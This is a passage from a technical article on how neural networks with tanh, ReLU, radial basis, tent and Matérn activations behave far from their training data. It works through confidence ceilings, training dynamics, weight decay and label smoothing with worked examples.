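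*Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (Van Nuland, 2023) uses this symmetry to show that networks with one hidden layer are more limited than networks with two. A smoothed logical AND, close to 1 where two inputs are both large and 0 where either is negative, breaks the symmetry, so any network with one hidden layer of this kind is off by at least about a quarter somewhere, however many units it has. A network with two hidden layers can approximate the function everywhere. In a deeper tanh network, the signs in the first layer still determine the limit and the cones stay the same, but the later layers combine the signs non-linearly, so opposite directions no longer have to balance.

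In a small enough network, confidence is highest infinitely far from the data. Suppose a two-class network has one hidden layer, no more hidden units than inputs, and linearly independent weight vectors. Then some direction $u$ gives every $w_j^\top u$ the sign that favours class 1. Moving along $u$ from any starting point steadily raises the gap, which approaches $B\sum_j \lvert W_{1j} - W_{2j}\rvert + b_1 - b_2$, the largest value the bound allows for class 1. The first row of the table is an example.

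Such a network therefore cannot assign a class a closed region around its training data. Gori and Scarselli (1998), in *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?*, made this point about sigmoidal networks long before the ReLU theorem. The boundaries can be closed if the network has more hidden units than inputs, but they proved that deciding whether a given network has closed boundaries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They concluded that these networks are unsuitable for systems that must reliably reject patterns belonging to no class.

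### Nothing pulls the prediction towards chance

For predictions to become uniform far out in every direction, every logit gap would have to vanish at infinity, meaning that its size falls below any chosen tolerance outside a large enough ball. Van Nuland proved that in a network with two or more inputs and one hidden layer, a gap can do this only if it is zero everywhere, whatever the activation function. A network whose logit gaps are all zero would also give every class probability $1/K$ on the training data.

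The reason is that each hidden unit ignores movement at right angles to its weight vector. For two units, write the gap as $g(x) = g_1(w_1^\top x) + g_2(w_2^\top x)$, and choose $v_1$ at right angles to $w_1$ and a longer $v_2$ at right angles to $w_2$. Then for every $t$,

$$g(x) = g(x + t v_1) + g(x + t v_2) - g(x + t v_1 + t v_2),$$

because the terms that depend on $t$ cancel. If $g$ vanished at infinity, all three terms on the right would shrink to zero as $t$ grew. The left side does not depend on $t$, so it would have to be zero already. The same cancellation works for any number of units, with more terms.

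Exact uniformity is therefore impossible, but a network can come close. Van Nuland also proved that a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function that vanishes at infinity to within any tolerance on all inputs at once. In two dimensions, the construction sums many units that point in evenly spaced directions, each with a small weight. Their contributions add up near the origin, and farther out at most a few are active at any one point. So there are tanh classifiers that are accurate on their data and nearly uniform far from it. Ordinary training does not favor them, because it measures the loss only on the training data, where other weights can do just as well.

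The gap a trained network produces depends on how the signs line up. In the 512-unit example, if every weight difference had size 0.1 and the signs combined at random, the far-away gap between two classes would have a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{512}$, or about 2.3, against a maximum of 51.2. In a two-class problem, a gap of 2.3 means a confidence of 0.91. Trained signs aren't random, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests why a network's confidence can be well below a ceiling of practically 1 and still far from chance.

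### An experiment in two dimensions

The tanh result of Grefsrud and colleagues, probabilities near 0.8 where ReLU networks gave 1, fits this picture. They compared six methods. Four use neural networks:

- an ordinary ensemble of 20 networks;
- an ensemble that biases equal numbers of its members towards each class, so that they disagree where data are scarce;
- evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs a distribution over class probabilities;
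- Monte Carlo dropout.

The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates the distribution of the inputs as well as their classes. The networks in the main study had three hidden layers of 200 units.

A data point's distance from the origin followed a different gamma distribution for each class, and its angle was uniformly random, so only the distance helped predict the class. One class has a longer tail, so its true probability approaches 1 far from the origin. A ReLU network that is certain of that class there is therefore nearly right, but only by luck, because it had no training data in that region to support the answer. The experiment tests whether a method's confidence reflects the absence of data, not whether its predictions are accurate at radius 1,000.

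With tanh, the estimates behind the average of 0.8 differ greatly. Grefsrud and colleagues report that on the first of their two datasets the estimates "vary wildly" with the angle, too much to be reliable in practice. Cones would produce this pattern. In two dimensions, 200 first-layer units can cut the plane into as many as 400 wedges, each with its own limit. The test points at radius 700 to 1,000 lay along only five directions, so once a network has levelled off, they sample at most five of these limits. The 0.8 is also the average probability of one class, and could combine some directions near certainty with others near chance.

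Tanh improved the networks' own uncertainty estimates in some cases. On the second dataset, the uncertainty of both ensembles rose with distance when they had at least 1,000 training points. On the first dataset, only evidential deep learning showed a rise. A few ReLU networks also gave less extreme answers far from the training data, but these had learned badly and did poorly on ordinary test data, whereas some tanh networks became more uncertain without losing accuracy. However, the effect depended on the dataset and the amount of training data, and Grefsrud and colleagues concluded that changing the activation was not a robust solution.

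The mixture model's confidence far from the training data stayed close to 0.5 when the training set was small, but drifted towards 1 as the set grew, possibly because of numerical errors in very small densities.

Grefsrud and colleagues also varied the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, between 0.001 and 0.1, and found no major influence on their results. They ran this comparison on ReLU networks, where smaller weights only mean that the network approaches certainty farther from the training data. The result therefore doesn't show whether the size of the weights matters in a tanh network, where the weights set the ceiling on confidence.

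### How soon the output levels off

A limit on confidence far from the training data is of little use if it applies only at extremely large distances. In their paper on extrapolation and physical laws, Dakhmouche and Gorji state informally that a tanh or sigmoid network converges exponentially to a constant as it approaches the border of the training domain. If this were true as worded, the network would already be almost constant at the edge of its data.

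Their proof establishes only convergence as the single input goes to infinity. With training data up to $x_{\max}$, it gives positive constants $C$ and $\kappa$ with

$$\lvert f(x) - f_\infty \rvert \le C\,e^{-\kappa (x - x_{\max})} \quad \text{as } x \to \infty.$$

Both constants depend on the weights. At the border the right-hand side equals $C$, which can be large, so the inequality does not guarantee that the output is near its limit there. The exponential comes from the tail of tanh, $\lvert \tanh t - \operatorname{sgn} t \rvert \le 2e^{-2\lvert t\rvert}$. The first-layer weights determine the rate, so convergence is slow if one of them is tiny.

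Suppose the training data lie between −10 and 10. The function $\tanh(0.01x)$ is only 0.10 at $x = 10$ and does not reach 0.99 until $x$ is about 265. The function $\tanh(x - 50)$ is almost exactly −1 on all the training data and stays there until $x$ gets close to 50, where it switches to almost 1. Both functions satisfy the inequality with suitable constants. In a classifier, a unit like the second could reverse the prediction well outside the data, long after the network's output seemed to have settled.

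With several inputs, the rate also depends on direction. Along a ray, a first-layer unit saturates at a rate proportional to $\lvert w_j^\top u \rvert$, which shrinks to zero at the edge of a cone. For a unit with a weight vector of length 1 and no bias, a ray one degree from the edge has to extend a distance of about 152 before the output reaches 0.99. No single rate therefore holds for all directions, and adding units to the network puts more directions close to an edge.

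Dakhmouche and Gorji, like Toller and colleagues, see the levelling off as a weakness. They explain that a tanh unit satisfies the differential equation $h' = w(1 - h^2)$, whose right side is zero at $h = 1$ and $h = -1$, so the unit's output stops changing as it nears either value. On synthetic functions, their standard sigmoid network extrapolated best when the target was itself a tanh, with a mean squared error of 0.0018. On a sine, the error was 1.172, whereas always predicting zero would give an error of at most 1. Adding together subnetworks of different depths cut the sine error to 0.082. The combined network is still a finite sum of sigmoid networks and must also level off eventually, so the improvement is limited to the region just beyond the data, before the output levels off.

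## How the weights set the height of the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the output weights, which training adjusts. A ceiling that is low at the start of training will usually rise, because the standard loss function keeps falling as the output weights grow.

### Why training raises the ceiling

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p_y(x)$ over the training examples, where $y$ is the correct class. In terms of logit gaps, one example contributes

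$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}\Big).$$

Suppose the network classifies every training example correctly, so every gap $z_y - z_k$ is positive. Multiplying the output weights and biases by some $c > 1$ multiplies each gap by $c$, which shrinks each exponential and lowers the loss. As $c$ grows, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite weights minimise it. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) gives this argument for linear models, but it also works on top of tanh units, since the scaling leaves the hidden layers unchanged. The largest possible gap $D$ grows by the same factor. For two classes, doubling $D$ from 4 to 8 raises the ceiling from 0.982 to 0.9997.

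Gradient descent does increase the weights in this way, though slowly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that some linear classifier can separate perfectly. They proved that with small enough steps the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t).$$

Here $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a gap of at least 1, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. An example with a large gap $m$ contributes a gradient of about $e^{-m}$, so the gap grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-m}$, which makes it grow like $\ln t$. The loss falls like $1/t$. Soudry and colleagues proved the same growth for multiclass classification with cross-entropy loss.

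The output layer is a linear classifier on the penultimate outputs. Soudry and colleagues say their result applies to it directly if those outputs eventually stop changing and are linearly separable. The training gaps and the far-away gaps then both grow in proportion to $\ln t$. In a two-class network whose largest far-away gap is $r$ times its smallest training gap, the shortfall from full confidence shrinks like $1/t$ on the least confident training examples and like $1/t^r$ where the far-away gap is largest.

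The known results for training all layers together are about unbounded activations. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) shows that once a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases fits its training data well enough, the norm of all its weights grows like $(\ln t)^{1/L}$. Multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^L$, so the logits again grow like $\ln t$. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends this to GELU, Swish, softplus and residual connections. The proofs need the output to grow as a fixed power of the weights, but a saturated tanh unit hardly responds to larger weights, so these theorems give no growth rate for a fully trained tanh network. The scaling argument still rules out a finite minimum.

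### The ceiling cannot be lower than training confidence

The ceiling covers every input, including the training examples, so it is at least as high as the network's confidence on any of them.

The training loss puts a lower bound on the ceiling. If the average loss is $\ell$, at least one training example has a loss of $\ell$ or less, so the network gives its correct class a probability of at least $e^{-\ell}$, and the ceiling must be at least that high. A ceiling of 0.9 keeps the average training loss above $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105, because the network can't give any class a probability above 0.9, even for the clearest training photograph. The ceiling need not reduce accuracy, because smaller logits can keep the classes in the same order.

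Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and followed it for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The last column below adds the bound $e^{-\ell}$, which holds for any network with that training loss, whatever its activation function.

| Epoch | Norm of output weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error | Ceiling is at least |
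|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% | 0.905 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% | 0.970 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% | 0.998 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% | 0.99997 |

The output weights kept growing roughly logarithmically after the network had fitted its training data. A tanh network with the same final training loss would have a confidence ceiling too close to 1 to be useful.

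This also helps explain why the confidence of Grefsrud and colleagues' tanh networks averaged only about 0.8 far from the training data. Their two classes overlap so much that even a perfect classifier would be right only about 74% of the time, and they stopped training when the validation loss no longer improved. Training like this does little to make a network very confident anywhere. On data that a network can fit perfectly, longer training would probably raise its confidence far from the data.

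### A single tanh unit

A two-class network with one input has a logit gap of $4\tanh(0.5x)$. Its training data are at $x = 1$ for class 1 and $x = -1$ for class 2. At both points the gap has size $4 \times 0.462 = 1.848$, which gives a confidence of 0.864. Far from the data, the size of the gap approaches 4 and the confidence approaches 0.982. Confidence is lowest at $x = 0$, between the classes, and rises as $|x|$ grows.

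Lowering the output weight from 4 to 2.2 would reduce confidence far from the training data to 0.90, but it would also reduce confidence on the training data to 0.73.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty such as $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ to the loss, which then has a finite minimum. In the one-unit example, let the output weight $v$ vary and keep the hidden weight at 0.5. At the minimum, the pull of the data equals the pull of the penalty:

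$$0.462\,(1 - p) = \lambda v,$$

where $p$ is the confidence on the training data. The solutions for four penalties are:

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Output weight $v$ | Confidence on the data | Confidence far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 0.669 | 0.822 |
| 0.01 | 4.71 | 0.898 | 0.991 |
| 0.001 | 8.58 | 0.981 | 0.9998 |
| 0.0001 | 12.75 | 0.997 | 0.999997 |

The weight decay rates in common use may be too weak to have much effect here. *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) conjectures that the usual rate of 0.0001 for ResNets, a family of image classifiers, is too small to have a regularising effect. Raising it as far as 0.001 improved the probabilities on test data, but at 0.003 the penalty could overwhelm the learning signal and make the weights collapse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found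 that a 110-layer ResNet trained with less weight decay was worse calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Hein and colleagues regard it as well known that weight decay alone reduces overconfidence, and they used a rate of 0.0005 for all their networks, including the ordinary one that was overconfident about house numbers.

Weight decay on the output layer seems to matter most. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) studies graph neural networks, which are usually underconfident. Adjusting the final layer's weight decay alone improved calibration far more than adjusting it in every layer, and the paper concludes that weight decay affects confidence essentially through that layer.

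With AdamW, a popular training algorithm, weight decay also gives a hard limit on each weight. One step has the form $w_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} - \eta\Delta_t$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the update $\Delta_t$ never exceeds 1 in size, then

$$\lvert w_t\rvert - \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \le (1 - \eta\lambda)\big(\lvert w_{t-1}\rvert - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\big).$$

Any excess over $1/\lambda$ shrinks at every step, and a weight that starts below $1/\lambda$ stays there. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) proves this for updates of limited size, and *On the $O(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{K^{1/4}})$ Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by $\ell_1$ Norm* (2025) proves the limit for AdamW itself under some assumptions. The limit is very loose. Grefsrud and colleagues used AdamW with $\lambda = 0.01$, which allows each weight to reach 100. With 200 tanh units in the penultimate layer, $D$ could then be as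 large as 40,000 even without biases.

### Early stopping and label smoothing

The weights grow only logarithmically, so the stopping time matters a lot early in training but very little later. Once the linear result applies, halving the number of steps lowers the smallest training gaps by only $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied linear classifiers with noisy labels and more parameters than training examples. The training data are then separable even though the classes overlap. With the right stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. Without stopping, the norm of the weights grows without limit and the probabilities stay wrong. The right time depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem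 describes the best that early stopping could do. Wu and colleagues proved that early stopping resembles weight decay. With matched settings, the two methods give weight vectors whose lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and whose directions differ by at most 45 degrees.

Stopping early can reduce accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 run above, the validation loss was lowest at epoch 50, but training on to epoch 4,000 cut the validation error from 12.4% to 8.9%. Soudry and colleagues explain that larger weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes, so the total loss can rise while the classifier improves. They advise against using validation loss to decide when to stop, although doing so would keep the ceiling lower.

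Label smoothing instead changes the target probability to $1 - \varepsilon$ for the correct class and divides $\varepsilon$ among the others, so an infinite gap between the correct logit and the rest is no longer optimal. The best gap gives a confidence of $1 - \varepsilon$. For 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that gap is about 9.1. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measured the gap between the largest logit and the average of the rest on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. In a network trained with label smoothing, the gaps on validation images centred on 9.1 and had fewer extreme values than without it. In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) show that such methods make the logits of linear classifiers cluster around finite targets instead of growing without limit.

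Label smoothing sets a target only for the training examples, and the ceiling can be well above that target. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two classes, the best gap is 2.197. The one-unit network reaches this gap at $x = \pm 1$ with an output weight of 4.75, which gives it a confidence of 0.991 far from the training data.

### What measurements there are

Other loss functions can also slow the growth of the output weights. Focal loss reduces the contribution of examples the model already classifies confidently. When *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) trained a linear model without weight decay, the norms of the model's weights and logits grew far larger under cross-entropy than under focal loss. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) combined cross-entropy with a squared-error term. In the three classifiers it tracked, the norm of the final-layer weights stayed much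 smaller throughout training than under cross-entropy alone.

Comparable measurements for bounded activations are hard to find. Grefsrud and colleagues trained tanh networks but did not report output-weight norms. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) offers indirect evidence. It trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 500 units to be unsure about examples of unfamiliar inputs, but they were still highly confident on many inputs far from the data. Replacing ReLU with sigmoid gave similar results, even though sigmoid outputs are bounded. Large output weights are one of several possible explanations.

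### Two units that cancel

A second tanh unit can bring the far-away gap back to zero. Take

$$3.28\,\big(\tanh(x) - \tanh(0.2x)\big).$$

For large $x$, both units approach 1 and their contributions cancel. On the training data, this network and the one-unit network have practically the same confidence and loss.

| Input $x$ | Confidence, one unit | Confidence, two units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training data) | 0.864 | 0.864 |
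| 3 | 0.974 | 0.818 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.686 |
| 10 | 0.982 | 0.529 |
| far-away limit | 0.982 | 0.5 |

The true ceiling of the two-unit network is 0.882, which it reaches near $x = 1.5$. The formula gives 0.9986 because it adds up the sizes of the output weights and ignores the cancellation.

The loss depends only on the network's outputs at $x = \pm 1$, so training does not favor this solution. In this example, gradient descent would even move away from it. The gap is $a_1\tanh(x) + a_2\tanh(0.2x)$. On the data its size is $0.762a_1 + 0.197a_2$, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore raises both, and the gap far from the data, $a_1 + a_2$, rises from zero.

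Weight decay doesn't help either. Among pairs of output weights that give a confidence of 0.864 on the data, the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 2.27 and 0.59. Both weights are positive, so they don't cancel, and the confidence far from the data is 0.946. The cancelling pair has a sum of squares almost four times as large. Van Nuland proved that a network with several inputs and one hidden layer cannot cancel exactly in every direction.

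### What the hidden weights do

In a network with one hidden layer, the size of the first-layer weights determines how soon the units saturate. It doesn't set the confidence ceiling directly, but it can affect it by changing how large the output weights have to be. If the hidden weight in the one-unit example is 3 instead of 0.5, the unit is almost saturated at $x = 1$. An output weight of 2.21 is then enough to reach the label-smoothing target of 0.9, and the confidence far from the data is 0.901 instead of 0.991.

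Ordinary training tends to increase the hidden weights as well. Suppose gradient descent with very small steps trains both $v$ and $w$ in the gap $v\tanh(wx)$ on the same two data points. Then $v^2 - \sinh^2 w$ stays constant, because both terms change at the same rate. If both weights start close to zero with the same sign, $w$ is about 2.09 by the time $v$ reaches 4. The confidence is then almost the same on the data (0.980) as far away (0.982).

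Limiting the output weights alone would not stop weight growth. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) considers a tanh or sigmoid placed directly before the softmax. The optimal logits are then finite, but the inputs to that function have no finite optimum, so enlarging the weights in earlier layers can still lower the training loss.

In deeper networks, the weights of the later hidden layers do affect the limit. Their inputs stay bounded, so even infinitely far away their units need not saturate, and the size of their weights matters. These layers may also receive combinations of values that never occurred in training. Suppose that two first-layer units compute $h_1 = \tanh(0.5x_1)$ and $h_2 = \tanh(0.5x_2)$, and that both inputs stay between −1 and 1 in the training data. Then $h_1 + h_2$ never exceeds 0.924. A second-layer unit that computes

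$$\tanh\big(10\,(h_1 + h_2 - 1.2)\big)$$

is below −0.99 on all the training data, where it acts almost like a constant bias. If both inputs are very large, $h_1 + h_2$ is close to 2 and the unit switches to 1. This shifts each logit by about twice the unit's output weight for that class, a change that the training data did nothing to test.

In very deep tanh networks, units can saturate even on ordinary inputs. *Robust Weight Initialization for Tanh Neural Networks with Fixed Point Analysis* (2024) examined the 1,000th layer of untrained networks with 32 units per layer, using 3,000 inputs between −1 and 1. When the initial weights varied too widely, activations in the deep layers tended to saturate towards specific values. Saturation in such a network therefore doesn't reliably indicate that an input is far from the training data.

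## Activations that return to zero far from the data

A tanh unit still contributes its full output far from the data, so the size of the output weights determines how confident the network can be there. If every hidden unit returned to zero instead, the output weights would have no effect. This happens in a radial basis function network, where the predictions become nearly uniform at a distance that hardly depends on the weights. The result does not extend to ordinary networks, where each unit applies its activation to a weighted sum.

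### Distance to the training data

A radial basis function network has one hidden unit for each training point $x_l$, and the unit's output depends on how far the input is from that point. The logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the output falls with distance. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point, and let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_l \lvert a_{kl} - a_{ml}\rvert$ over all pairs of classes. Hein and colleagues proved that if

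$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)},$$

then every class probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$.

The proof is short. No exponential in the sum exceeds $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, so no logit gap exceeds $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$ in size, and the condition on $r$ makes this at most $\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)$. The softmax probability $p_k$ is 1 divided by the sum of the $K$ terms $e^{z_m - z_k}$. Each term lies between $1/(1 + K\varepsilon)$ and $1 + K\varepsilon$, and therefore

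$$\frac{1}{K(1 + K\varepsilon)} \le p_k \le \frac{1 + K\varepsilon}{K} = \frac1K + \varepsilon.$$

The left side is at least $1/K - \varepsilon$, because $(1 - K\varepsilon)(1 + K\varepsilon) \le 1$.

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 51.2$, the same total that allowed the 512-unit tanh network a confidence indistinguishable from 1, the required distance for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is 2.51. Beyond that distance, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Making the output weights 100 times larger raises the distance only to 3.30, because it depends on the weights through the square root of a logarithm. The width of the units matters more, since lowering $\gamma$ to 0.01 with the original weights raises the distance to 25.1.

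The theorem depends on two features of the network. One is that the units measure distance. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert x - x_l\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2x_l^\top x + \lVert x_l\rVert^2,$$

and the first term grows in every direction. A weighted sum contains only a term like the second, which stays at zero in some directions. This is also why Van Nuland's theorem, which rules out logit gaps that vanish at infinity in networks with one hidden layer of weighted sums, does not apply.

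The other feature is the lack of output biases. With biases, the gap between two classes' logits would tend to the difference between their biases far from the data. A difference of 2.2 would give a two-class network a confidence of 0.90 there. Training could easily produce such a difference, for instance if one class were nine times as common as the other.

The guarantee is stated in terms of Euclidean distance and does not ensure that the network is confident on familiar inputs. If $\gamma$ is so large that new test images also lie beyond the required distance, the predictions on them are nearly uniform too. Hein and colleagues described proving a similar theorem for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

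### Tents and open space risk

Zhao and Griffin (2016), in *Suppressing the Unusual*, tried two local activations in an ordinary network, the Gaussian and the tent, each with a fixed width. They had noticed that a standard network for handwritten digits gave pure noise a confidence of about 99%, although its hidden features on the noise usually fell outside the range they had on real digits. They argued that an activation that suppresses both unusually high and unusually low values should prevent strong confidence at the network's output.

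Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, made the width of the tent adjustable:

$$\sigma(t) = \max(0, \delta - \lvert t\rvert).$$

Training sets $\delta$, which is both the height of the tent and half its width. They justify the tent with a quantity called open space risk, from earlier work on recognising unknown classes. Let $f$ be a non-negative function that is positive where a classifier recognises some class. Open space $O$ is everything farther than a chosen distance from all training points, and $S$ is the smallest ball containing everything nearer. The open space risk is

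$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx}.$$

Rozsa and Boult treat each hidden unit as a weak classifier of its own pre-activation, which is a single number. If the activation never decreases and is positive for positive inputs, it never falls below a positive constant beyond the largest pre-activation in training. Its integral from there to infinity is therefore infinite, and so is the risk. A tent activation encloses an area of $\delta^2$, so its risk is finite. With $\delta = 1$ and training data that cover pre-activations from −0.5 to 0.5, the area is 0.25 outside that range and 0.75 inside it, so the risk is 0.25/0.75, or one third.

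Tanh and ReLU both have infinite open space risk, even though tanh caps confidence and ReLU does not. Open space risk depends mostly on how far a response extends and little on its height, so a unit that levels off at 0.001 also has infinite risk. The measure is therefore more about whether confidence returns to chance than whether it stays below 1.

The experiments do not test either claim. Rozsa and Boult measured accuracy on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes, and reported large gains over ReLU networks. They did not measure confidence far from the training data. A flat activation can also make an attack fail merely by removing the gradient that the attack follows. No later study seems to have tested tent networks with stronger attacks or on inputs far from the data.

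### From one unit to a network

The proof for tents treats a unit as a function of its pre-activation. If the network's input has two or more dimensions, the same unit has infinite open space risk as a function of that input.

A unit that computes $\max(0, 1 - \lvert x_1\rvert)$ from two inputs outputs zero outside the strip where $x_1$ is between −1 and 1, but the strip extends forever in the $x_2$ direction. The unit therefore still has its maximum output of 1 at the point $(0, 1{,}000{,}000)$. If the logit gap is five times the unit's output, confidence there is 0.993, the same as at the origin. A Gaussian unit behaves the same way, because its output also doesn't change when the input moves at right angles to its weight vector.

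Adding more units does not remove the strips. Wang and Qu (2019), in *Approximation capabilities of neural networks on unbounded domains*, studied networks with two inputs and one hidden layer whose activation is bounded and tends to a limit at each end, as tanh, tents and Gaussians do. Unless the output of such a network is zero everywhere, its absolute value has an infinite integral over the plane, and even over half of it. This result does not apply to radial basis function networks, or to ReLU networks with two hidden layers, which can approximate any function with a finite integral.

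If a network's first layer has fewer units than inputs, some direction in input space is at right angles to every weight vector in that layer. Moving a training image any distance in that direction leaves the network's output unchanged, whatever the activation function, so a prediction made with 99% confidence stays at 99%. Convolutional first layers usually have more outputs than inputs and can avoid this failure.

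Even then, the units return to zero slowly. Take a network with 3,072 inputs, as for CIFAR-10, and a tent unit with $\delta = 1$, no bias and a weight vector of length 1. At a distance of 55 from the origin, roughly the greatest distance between two valid images, the unit is still active in about 68% of directions. At a distance of 5,500, it is active in 0.8% of them, so in a layer of 10,000 such units, about 80 would still be active at a typical point.

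Along almost every ray, all the first-layer units eventually reach zero. The exceptions are rays at right angles to some weight vector, which together have zero volume. But on rays close to these exceptions, units can stay nonzero out to arbitrarily large distances, so no single distance is enough for all directions, unlike in the radial basis theorem.

### What the later biases decide

Once the first layer outputs zero, the later layers receive the same input in every direction. A network with a local first layer therefore makes the same prediction far from the data along almost all rays, whereas a tanh network makes one prediction per cone. The later layers' biases and the weights between them determine this shared prediction, which need not be uniform over the classes.

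Suppose a two-class network has one input and a logit gap of

$$6\max(0, 1 - \lvert x\rvert) - 3.$$

The training data are at $x = 0$ for class 1 and at $x = \pm 1$ for class 2. The network classifies all of them correctly with a confidence of 0.953. It also assigns every input beyond $\pm 1$, however far away, to class 2 with the same confidence, because training has made the unit's zero output evidence for class 2. Longer training makes the prediction far from the data more confident, as it does with tanh.

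In a deeper network, setting the biases to zero does not help if the later layers also use tents or Gaussians, because both functions peak at zero. A second-layer tent unit with zero bias that receives only zeros gives its largest output. If the logit gap is five times that output, the confidence far from the data is again 0.993. The unit outputs zero there only if its bias is outside the range where the tent is nonzero.

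Several designs give uniform predictions. One uses tents only in the penultimate layer, with ReLU layers before it. Along a ray, the tents' pre-activations are eventually affine in the scale $\alpha$. If each has a non-zero slope, every tent's output reaches zero and the logits equal the output biases. If those biases are equal, every class gets probability exactly $1/K$. As in ProoD, the growth of the ReLU layers' outputs helps, here by pushing the pre-activations outside the range where the tents are non-zero. A tanh layer lower down would stop that growth, and the pre-activations could settle within that range. The same can happen in directions where the ReLU units below switch off.

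Two layers of tents can also act as a radial basis unit. Zhao and Griffin proved that two layers of local units can decide, as accurately as desired, whether an input is inside a given ball. For a centre $c$ in $d$ dimensions, their construction with Gaussians is

$$s_i = e^{-\lambda^2 (x_i - c_i)^2}, \qquad y = e^{-(s_1 + \dots + s_d - d)^2},$$

and the input counts as inside if $y$ exceeds a threshold. The bias of $-d$ matters, since it puts the second unit at its peak only when all the first-layer units are at theirs. However, $y$ does not vanish in every direction. If only one coordinate moves away, the sum falls by 1 and $y$ never drops below $e^{-1}$, or 0.37.

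With tents of width $\delta = 1$ in both layers and $\lambda = 1$, the same arrangement gives

$$y = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lvert x_i - c_i\rvert\Big).$$

This is exactly zero outside a bounded region around $c$. A classifier that adds up such blocks, with equal output biases, assigns every class the same probability outside all of their regions. A second hidden layer therefore removes the limitation of one, although the weights must take a very particular form. Zhao and Griffin regard a network with one block per training example as infeasible. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it would need about 154 million first-layer units.

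Their practical networks instead insert local activations after the convolutional layers and add a Gaussian layer at the end. The networks also train on noisy copies of the average training image as examples of nonsense. Any low confidence on noise may therefore come from this training as well as from the activations.

### Matérn activations

Another approach is to choose the activation so that the network resembles a Gaussian process whose predictions return to the prior far from the data. A Gaussian process prior is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $\kappa(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. Predictions return to the prior if it is stationary, meaning that the kernel depends only on the difference $x - x'$.

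A network with random weights also defines a distribution over functions. With one hidden layer and suitably scaled output weights, this distribution tends to a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide, with kernel

$$\kappa(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w^\top x + b)\,\sigma(w^\top x' + b)\big].$$

Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, worked backwards from the kernel to the activation. They chose the Matérn family, a standard set of stationary kernels with a length scale $\ell$ and a parameter $\nu$ that controls how smooth the functions are. Up to a constant, the resulting activation is

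$$\sigma(t) = t^{\,\nu - 1/2}\, e^{-\sqrt{2\nu}\,t/\ell} \quad \text{for } t > 0,$$

and zero for negative $t$. With $\nu = 3/2$ and $\ell = 1$ it rises from zero, peaks at $t = 0.58$ and decays. As $\nu$ grows, it approaches a Gaussian bump. For $\nu$ above 1/2 the activation is zero at $t = 0$, unlike a tent, so later layers of such units without biases would pass a zero input on as zero.

The random network does not reproduce the Matérn kernel exactly. For one input, weights of ±1 and Gaussian biases with variance $\sigma_b^2$, its kernel is proportional to

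$$e^{-x^2/2s^2}\;\kappa_{\text{Matérn}}(x, x')\;e^{-x'^2/2s^2}, \qquad s^2 = 2\sigma_b^2 + \ell^2.$$

The two outer factors form an envelope centred on the origin, because the biases rarely place a unit far from there. With $\sigma_b = 1$ and $\ell = 0.5$, the variance at $x = 3$ is 1.8% of its value at zero.

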